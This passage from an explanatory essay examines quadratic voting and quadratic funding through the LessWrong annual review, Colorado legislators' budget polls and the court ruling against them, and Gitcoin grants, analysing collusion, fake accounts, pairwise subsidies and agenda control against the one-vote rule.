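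These comparisons do not isolate the effect of quadratic voting. Karma comes from different people than the review votes do, and they vote soon after a post appears and may only be showing that they enjoyed it. Review voters look back after a year or more, see other members' reviews and decide what was most important. Even with one vote per post, a review might produce a ranking very different from karma.

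A better test would count the same review ballots twice, once at full strength and once with every positive vote reduced to 1 and every negative vote to −1. The results posts for the 2018, 2019 and 2020 rounds compare the ranking with karma, or one group of voters with another, but do not include this test. The 30 votes against *Realism about Rationality* show that the method can greatly change one post's score, but not how often it changes which posts win or whether the changes are improvements. The LessWrong team has also used quadratic voting to choose discussion topics for a staff retreat, but was not sure it worked much better than a simple average.

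### Whose votes count most

In the 2020 round, the winner depended on which voters the organizers counted. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) shows that microCOVID, a tool for estimating the risk of catching Covid-19 from everyday activities, won by a wide margin among all voters. The top post among members with at least 1,000 karma was a draft report on when advanced AI might arrive. The report had an even clearer lead among members of the Alignment Forum, a companion site for AI safety researchers.

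The only other change to the top 10 was that the posts in tenth and eleventh place swapped positions. When Raemon gave members with 1,000 karma three times the weight of other voters, microCOVID still came first. He suggested awarding extra prize money to both winners. A commenter was not surprised that experienced members would prefer technical work on AI. The two groups may have disagreed about what the review should reward, and a more precise measure of how strongly each person felt would not resolve that disagreement.

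The site later replaced the threefold weighting with a more gradual system. Since the 2023 round, it has multiplied each review vote by the weight of the voter's strong vote. If a member with a strong-vote weight of 9 calls a post good, its score rises by 9. If a newer member with a weight of 2 calls the same post a crucial piece of progress, its score rises by 18. The second vote adds only twice as much to the score, even though it uses 45 times as many points.

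This departs from the equal budgets that supporters of voice credits usually assume. Because the number of votes grows with the square root of the credits spent, giving one voter 4.5 times the weight of another is like giving them about 20 times as many credits, if both spend their full budgets. Raemon defended some weighting because long-standing members had shown good judgment, but acknowledged that karma was a messy measure of it. If karma does reflect judgment, the weights may help the community identify good work. They also make the final score a mixture of reputation and strength of feeling.

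### Downvoting to help other posts

After the first round, a commenter showed that voters could save points by voting against rival posts. In the commenter's example, there are 50 posts, and casting n votes on a post costs n² points. Casting 10 votes for each of five favorites costs 500 points. Casting 9 votes for each favorite and 1 against each of the other 45 posts has the same effect on the ranking but costs 405 + 45 = 450 points.

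The saving is much smaller with LessWrong's actual point values, where the first ballot uses 275 points and the second 270. But the error in that round made the first negative vote free, so the second ballot would have used only 225. The commenter had subtracted 2 from all of their own votes, partly for this reason, and saw little sign that anyone else had done the same. Another commenter suggested having the software center each ballot on zero to remove the advantage of this tactic. A member of the team was reluctant because a negative vote could no longer simply mean that someone disliked a post.

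Voters can use the same tactic to favor one subject over another. As AI posts came to dominate LessWrong, a member complained that people who wanted fewer of them had a reason to vote against them all, regardless of quality. Someone with 500 points could cast one vote for each of 250 posts on other subjects and one against each of 250 AI posts, putting each favored post two votes further ahead of each AI post. Creating the same gap with only positive votes would take two votes for each favored post, or 750 points in total. AI enthusiasts could do the same to posts on other subjects.

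The member proposed ranking the two subjects separately, which would remove the reason to vote against one to help the other. The team replied that it would probably separate them when presenting the top 50, and might look slightly further down the list if AI posts took most of the places. It did not want to do much more than that because it feared distorting the results.

Raemon had already suggested another remedy in 2022, which was to allow only one negative vote, worth −4 and using 10 points. Voters could then no longer use votes of −1, which use few points, to push down everything outside their favorites. One reader objected that these votes could be useful, and thought the right design depended on whether the community wanted to reward posts that many people mildly liked or posts that divided opinion.

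## Community budgets, agenda control and collusion

People have more reason to manipulate a vote that divides a fixed sum of money than one that produces a ranking, like the LessWrong review. A LessWrong member who disagrees with the ranking can ignore it, but a budget decision binds the whole group because money given to one project is no longer available for another.

### The Colorado budget polls

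In April 2019, more than 100 bills in the Colorado legislature still needed a total of over $120 million, but budget writers had set aside only about $40 million. The Colorado Sun (2019) describes how the Democrats, who controlled both chambers, decided which bills to fund. In 2018 Chris Hansen, a Denver representative, had given each House Democrat 15 votes to cast for 15 bills. This produced what he called "this big blob" of bills with roughly equal totals. A friend then put Hansen in touch with Weyl, and the House Democrats tried quadratic voting in 2019.

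Each lawmaker had 100 credits, according to a later description in Colorado Politics' *Colorado conservatives sue to block 'quadratic voting' by legislative Democrats* (2023). Members voted anonymously on a computer and could do so in their own offices.

A bill on the pay gap between men and women came first, and health care bills took five of the top ten places. Hansen said that members had cast extra votes for the bills they most wanted but had not used their whole voting budget on their own bills. Most of the bills they chose had started in the House, perhaps because members knew less about the Senate's bills.

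The poll was only advisory. Senate Democrats had ranked their favorite bills instead, partly because they worried about glitches in the new software. After leaders reconciled the two lists, the Democrats funded more than 40 bills, in part by trimming the cost of lower priorities. Leaders also decided some low-ranked bills were too important to ignore, including an overhaul of sales tax collection. Two major referendum proposals, on sports betting and on ending taxpayer refunds, got fewer votes than their importance suggested. Hansen thought members had saved their credits because they expected those bills to get money anyway. LessWrong members had worried about the same tactic, but Colorado's leaders could correct for it because they made the final decision.

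Nobody can tell whether quadratic voting changed which bills got money. Hansen said his colleagues would "undoubtedly" have funded many of them under any procedure. The 2018 poll, which used one vote per bill, doesn't settle the question because it covered different bills. Senator Rachel Zenzinger, Hansen's counterpart in the Senate, thought simple ranking had produced a similar outcome with less trouble. The trial also provides little evidence about indifferent majorities, since the voters all belonged to one party and choosing between bills was part of their job.

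State officials later used the method elsewhere. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting in Colorado* describes a task force on behavioral health, made up of ten public and private agencies, that voted on 19 proposals. A proposal to create a new state agency had strong support, and the governor endorsed it. The governor's office did not adopt the results of some other polls, which disappointed some participants. In 2021 the Democrats in both chambers used quadratic voting to compare more than 80 bills competing for $50 million, and Senate Republicans held their own poll in 2022. RadicalxChange, which supplied the software, says the 2021 poll gave a clear picture of the group's priorities. Its account gives no turnout figures and does not show what the results of any poll would have been with one vote per item.

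In July 2023 a conservative think tank and a local resident sued to stop the legislature's quadratic voting polls. The judge sided with them in the Denver District Court's *Order re: Determination of Questions of Law* (2024). He called quadratic voting lawful and useful when legislators do it openly, but found that these polls were secret ballots and broke the state's open meetings law. RadicalxChange had sent each legislator a private link and destroyed the individual score sheets after adding up the votes. The judge reasoned that a legislator's ranking of bills can reveal strategy and "trading relationships", which the public has a right to know. House Democrats replaced the system that spring, when they had about $22 million to divide, according to Goodland's *The votes are in and here's what Colorado lawmakers want to spend money on*.

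### Gitcoin and quadratic funding

Gitcoin, an online platform that gives grants to open-source software and other public goods, has used a related rule since 2018. Under quadratic funding, people donate money to projects, and a central pool adds a subsidy. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

The square root of a donation corresponds to the number of votes in quadratic voting. If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100, and the project is due the square of that sum, $10,000, of which $9,900 is subsidy. If ten people give the same $100 in total, at $10 each, the square roots add up to only about 31.6, and their project is due $1,000, of which $900 is subsidy. Gitcoin scales the subsidies to fit a pool that is usually $50,000 to $200,000 per round, which leaves their ratio unchanged.

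The project with ten times as many donors therefore gets 11 times the subsidy. A count of donors would favor it by 10 to 1, and a quadratic vote with the same spending by only 3.2 to 1. Because quadratic funding squares the sum of the square roots, it protects a small group with strong preferences much less than quadratic voting does. This suits its purpose of supporting goods that benefit many people.

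For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had managed Gitcoin funding rounds. Six complained that the rule rewarded the most popular projects too heavily, and several called it a "popularity contest". One said that donors had no time to read every description, so a project's success depended on how many people could recall its name. Another said that a project with many friends in the field could "farm" the system. Giving is optional on Gitcoin, but these accounts suggest that personal connections, as well as strength of preference, influence which projects people give to.

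Miller and colleagues trace the problem to the theory's assumption that people are selfish. Suppose two people would benefit from one project and a third person would benefit equally from another. Nine friends of the third person also donate, purely for that person's sake. If everyone gives $1, the formula assigns a subsidy of $2 to the first project and $90 to the second, so the second gets 98 per cent of the pool while helping half as many people. Dividing the pool in proportion to the number of donors would give it 83 per cent. The friends' honest donations have the same effect as donations from nine fake accounts.

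### Sharing the cost of votes

Ten votes cost one person 100 credits. If two people cast five votes each, the total is still ten, but the cost is 25 + 25 = 50 credits. In general, V votes split equally among k people cost V²/k credits.

People who want different things can exploit this by trading votes. The LessWrong post *Quadratic voting and collusion* gives the example of two friends with $100 each, who each care only about a different cause on the ballot. If each friend spends everything on their own cause, each cause gets 10 votes. If each friend instead spends $50 on each cause, they each buy about 7.07 votes per cause, so each cause gets about 14.1 votes. With k friends and k causes, splitting the money evenly multiplies each cause's votes by √k.

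Trades like this can change results. Suppose ten members of a club want a bike shelter and ten others want a tool library, and each proposal faces 120 votes against it. If each group puts all its credits into its own proposal, it casts 100 votes and loses. If all 20 members split their credits evenly between the two proposals, each gets about 141 votes and both pass. If the original votes matched people's stakes, each proposal does more harm than good, so passing both leaves the community worse off.

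A commenter under the post objected that this is ordinary political organizing, like the Teamsters union joining forces with the civil rights movement in the 1960s, and asked how anyone could tell such solidarity from collusion. The post's author replied that quadratic voting is supposed to measure how much people care, and that sharing the cost defeats this purpose in much the same way as letting some people vote twice. Both have a point. A coalition can win better policies for its members, and persuading someone to care about a cause changes that person's stake. But when people vote for a cause only because someone will return the favor, the totals no longer show how much anyone cares about it.

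Groups with a single shared aim can gain even more when votes cost money. Someone acting alone counts only their own benefit from an extra vote, but members of a group of ten acting together count the benefit to all ten, so each buys ten times as many votes. Weyl derives this result for groups of any size. In the community of 100, an organized minority of ten with a stake of 5 each would buy 500 units of votes instead of 50, beating the majority's 90.

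If all 90 members of the majority also organized, they would buy 90 times as many votes, or 8,100 units. The organized minority could then win only if each of its members had a stake above 81, compared with 9 when everyone acts alone. These figures assume that each vote stays equally likely to be pivotal. Quadratic voting with money thus gives an intense minority much less protection when both sides are well organized. With equal budgets of credits, a group that already spends everything on its shared aim gains nothing from organizing, though it can still trade votes with other groups.

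A person with several accounts can save money by splitting votes among them, just as a group of friends can. Ten votes cost 100 from one account but only 50 when split evenly between two. The lower price also gives that person a reason to buy twice as many votes. If each of the ten minority members with a stake of 5 secretly opened a second account, the minority would buy 100 votes and beat the majority's 90. If every new account comes with its own free credits, a second account doubles its owner's votes.

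### How many conspirators it takes

Weyl argues that collusion and fraud are unlikely to do serious harm in a large population. He calculated his figures for an electorate the size of California's, in which people buy votes with money and a few care far more than everyone else. Like his results on turnout, the figures are approximate.

Weyl finds that if nobody expects collusion, three to seven of the people with the most extreme preferences could be enough to distort the result, and they could easily avoid detection. However, each member may be tempted to let the others pay. When the two sides are evenly balanced, every member does better by secretly buying fewer votes than they promised. When one side is ahead, it takes nearly 100 people to form a harmful agreement that no member wants to break.

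The outcome also depends on what other voters expect. If they know that a group may be trying to overturn the result, they think a close vote is more likely and buy more votes. In a calculation based on California's same-sex marriage referendum, collusion among the 100 strongest opponents would raise inefficiency from 0.058 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, on a scale where a coin toss scores 50 per cent. Weyl estimates that significant damage would take about a thousand colluders.

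The estimated number of fake identities needed is one to two dozen if the fraud is unexpected and hundreds of thousands if people partly expect it. This offers online communities little reassurance, since opening a dozen accounts is easy on many sites. The smaller estimate also grows only with the sixth root of the population. If the same scaling held in a group of 400, roughly the number of voters in recent LessWrong reviews, two to four accounts would be enough.

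Park and Rivest conclude in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting* that Weyl's analysis does not eliminate the problem of collusion. They think any community that uses quadratic voting for high-stakes decisions would have to address it. Georgescu and colleagues likewise say Weyl's results show that the method is "somewhat robust" to certain kinds of collusion and fraud.

### Secret ballots and their costs

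A secret ballot makes a vote trade hard to enforce. If the two friends with $100 each keep their deal, each cause gets 14.1 votes. If one of them breaks it and spends the full $100 on their own cause, that cause gets 17.1 votes and the other gets 7.1. Each friend does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so trades should fail between selfish people who can't check each other's votes.

*Quadratic voting and collusion* gives two reasons why people might trade anyway. People who can accurately predict each other's reasoning may know in advance whether the other will keep the deal. Many people also keep promises that nobody can check. But most people trust only a limited number of friends this much, which restricts how far they can multiply their votes.

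Park and Rivest want the size of every vote to stay secret, as well as the side it supports, because a published list of amounts can help a vote buyer check that voters did what they were paid to do. In their example, the first vote costs one cent and someone pays two like-minded voters to spend exactly $42.13 each. Even if the list omits names, the buyer can look for two payments of $42.13. The buyer gets about 130 votes for $84.26, whereas one person would have to pay $168.52 for them. Park and Rivest illustrate a secret system with wax. A voter pays v² in cash for a block weighing v and drops it into a candidate's container. Officials melt the wax before they weigh it, so nobody can work out the sizes of the separate blocks.

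This degree of secrecy makes other safeguards harder to use. Weyl expects the authorities to notice suspiciously large purchases, which they cannot do if nobody can see who bought what. Some commenters under *Quadratic voting and collusion* worried that dishonest officials could announce a false result. Others replied that cryptography can prove a count correct without revealing anyone's vote, although people still have to trust whoever registers the voters.

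In a legislature, secrecy also conflicts with accountability. The Denver ruling requires Colorado's lawmakers to vote openly if they use quadratic voting, so a lawmaker who trades votes can check whether a partner kept the deal. A private club faces no such rule, but its members may want to know how the people who run it voted.

### Verified membership and discounts for voting together

Checking identities is the most direct defense against fake accounts. In Park and Rivest's polling place, an official compares each voter's identity document with a list and crosses off the name. Forums that allow pseudonyms cannot easily do this, but they can require that an account be old enough or have earned karma, as LessWrong did in its first review. This makes fake accounts slower to prepare, but it also excludes genuine newcomers. Neither method stops real people from colluding.

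In *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, Vitalik Buterin proposed a way to limit the damage from both. He first shows that the subsidy in quadratic funding is a sum over pairs of donors. If two people give $9 and $16 to a project, the formula sets its total funding at (3 + 4)² = $49. Subtracting their own $25 leaves a subsidy of $24, which is 2 × 3 × 4. With more donors, each pair adds twice the product of the square roots of their donations.

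Under the ordinary formula, two people could each give $10,000 to a fake project that pays the money back to them, and collect $20,000 in subsidy. Buterin's remedy is to multiply each pair's subsidy by

D / (D + T)

where T measures how much the two people have given to the same projects and D is a number that the organizers choose. For each project, they multiply the square roots of the two people's donations, and T is the sum of these products. If D is 100, two people who each give $1 to one project have a T of 1 and lose only about 1 per cent of their subsidy. The two who give $10,000 have a T of 10,000, so their subsidy falls from $20,000 to $198. However much they give, it can never exceed 2D, or $200.

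A larger group can still extract a lot, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts. The limit for k accounts is k(k − 1)D, which comes to $9,000 for ten accounts and $38,000 for 20. Buterin accepts that quadratic systems need some form of identity check, and suggests larger discounts for accounts whose owners have proved less about who they are. One reader noticed that conspirators could avoid the discount by never giving to the same project, with each persuading unsuspecting strangers to support a different fake one.

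Miller and colleagues built on the idea of discounting connected donors. Gitcoin used their version in 89 per cent of its funding rounds over about a year and a half, distributing just over $4 million. In their simulations, it produced higher welfare than ordinary quadratic funding when donors cared about one another, and the managers they interviewed strongly preferred it for distributing money. However, the researchers were evaluating their own design, and eight interviews cannot show whether the right projects got the money.

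People may also give to the same projects without colluding, because they share an interest. Another reader gave the example of donors who support every environmental proposal and see their subsidies shrink. Buterin agreed that the discount works against people with genuinely strong preferences, but argued that close-knit groups already have other ways to cooperate, so they need subsidies less than people from different backgrounds who rarely agree.

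This defense is less convincing for voting. A reader suggested giving less weight to people whose past votes closely match, but members of an intense minority often vote alike because they stand to lose the same thing. Suppose the software treated the ten minority members in the community of 100 as fully coordinated and removed their entire joint advantage. Their 12 votes each would then count together as the square root of 10 × 144, or about 38 votes, instead of 120. If the software treated the other 90 as independent, the minority would lose by 90 to 38 even though it had more at stake.

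### Control of the agenda

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Collusion In Quadratic Voting*, noted that fixed budgets could make control of the agenda more important. Suppose each of the 90 members of the majority spends one credit to cast one vote for a proposal, and each of the ten opponents spends all 100 credits to cast ten votes against it. The minority wins by 100 to 90. Then suppose a chair who sides with the majority adds three more proposals that would harm the minority just as much. If the ten spread their credits evenly, each can cast only five votes per proposal, and they lose all four by 90 to 50, while each member of the majority spends only four credits. The ten could still defeat one proposal, but they would lose the other three.

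A chair can also break up a project that a group supports. Ten people with 100 credits each can cast 100 votes for a park. If the chair holds separate votes on the land, the playground, the paths and the upkeep, and the supporters spread their credits evenly, they cast only 50 votes for each part. Opponents with a total of 60 votes would lose if the whole park were put to one vote, but they can stop it by casting all 60 against one essential part. Splitting does less harm when the parts don't depend on each other and face no opposition, because the supporters then cast 200 votes across the four parts instead of 100 for the whole park.

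A community can reduce the chair's power by letting members add or combine items, or by issuing new credits for each batch of proposals. But open nominations let organized groups flood the list, and new credits for each batch make it harder for voters to show that they care more about this month's questions than last month's.

Under the one-vote rule, adding items to the agenda does not use up anyone's right to vote on the others. If voting is optional and turnout is proportional to stakes, splitting a project into four equal parts cuts turnout on each part to a quarter for both sides, so the same side should usually stay ahead. But long agendas take time, so a chair can wear out the people who care by adding items. A chair can also hold the meeting when one side's supporters are at work.

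### How the one-vote rule compares

The table shows how much three tactics can multiply the votes for a cause. The figures hold if votes stay equally likely to change the outcome, every account gets its own credits, and people who trade votes would otherwise not vote on one another's items.

| Tactic | One-vote rule, voting optional | Quadratic voting with money | Quadratic voting with equal credits |
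|---|---|---|---|
| One person uses ten accounts | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| Ten people with one shared cause organize | Twice, if half of them would have voted anyway | 10 times | No gain if they already spend all their credits on it |
| Ten people with ten separate causes trade votes | 10 times | 10 times | 3.2 times |

The one-vote rule gives no special protection against fake accounts, and it protects less well against vote trading than equal credits do. Hanson originally argued that quadratic voting made collusion a bigger problem, because a group's advantage under ordinary voting stops growing once all its members are sure to vote and know which side they favor. He later corrected this, saying that trading votes within a group brings gains that keep growing with the group's size under both systems.

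A commenter under *Collusion In Quadratic Voting* argued that the one-vote rule rewards collusion more than quadratic voting does. If x votes cost x^p, the one-vote rule corresponds to an extremely large p. When k people with equal budgets each split their votes evenly over all k of their causes, each cause gets k^(1 − 1/p) times as many votes as it would if each person voted only for their own. For ten people, this multiplier is 1 under a flat price, 3.2 under the squared price and 10 under the one-vote rule. The commenter is right about trades between people with different causes and fixed budgets. Hanson's original argument still applies to people who share one cause and can buy as many votes as they like.

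Optional voting is particularly vulnerable to organized turnout because it depends on people with little at stake staying home. In the earlier example where the minority's members each have a stake of 5 and half of them turn out, the majority wins by 9 votes to 5 on average. If the minority brings all ten of its members to the meeting, it wins by 10 to 9 on average, even though it has less at stake in total.

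The majority can do the same when the minority has more at stake. In the earlier example, a minority whose members each have stakes of 12 leads by 6 votes to 4.5 on average, but it loses easily if a group leader persuades all 90 majority members to click a link. Under quadratic voting with money, each of those 90 members would have reason to buy only one unit of votes. If all ten minority members also took part and everyone bought votes individually, the minority would still win by 120 to 90.
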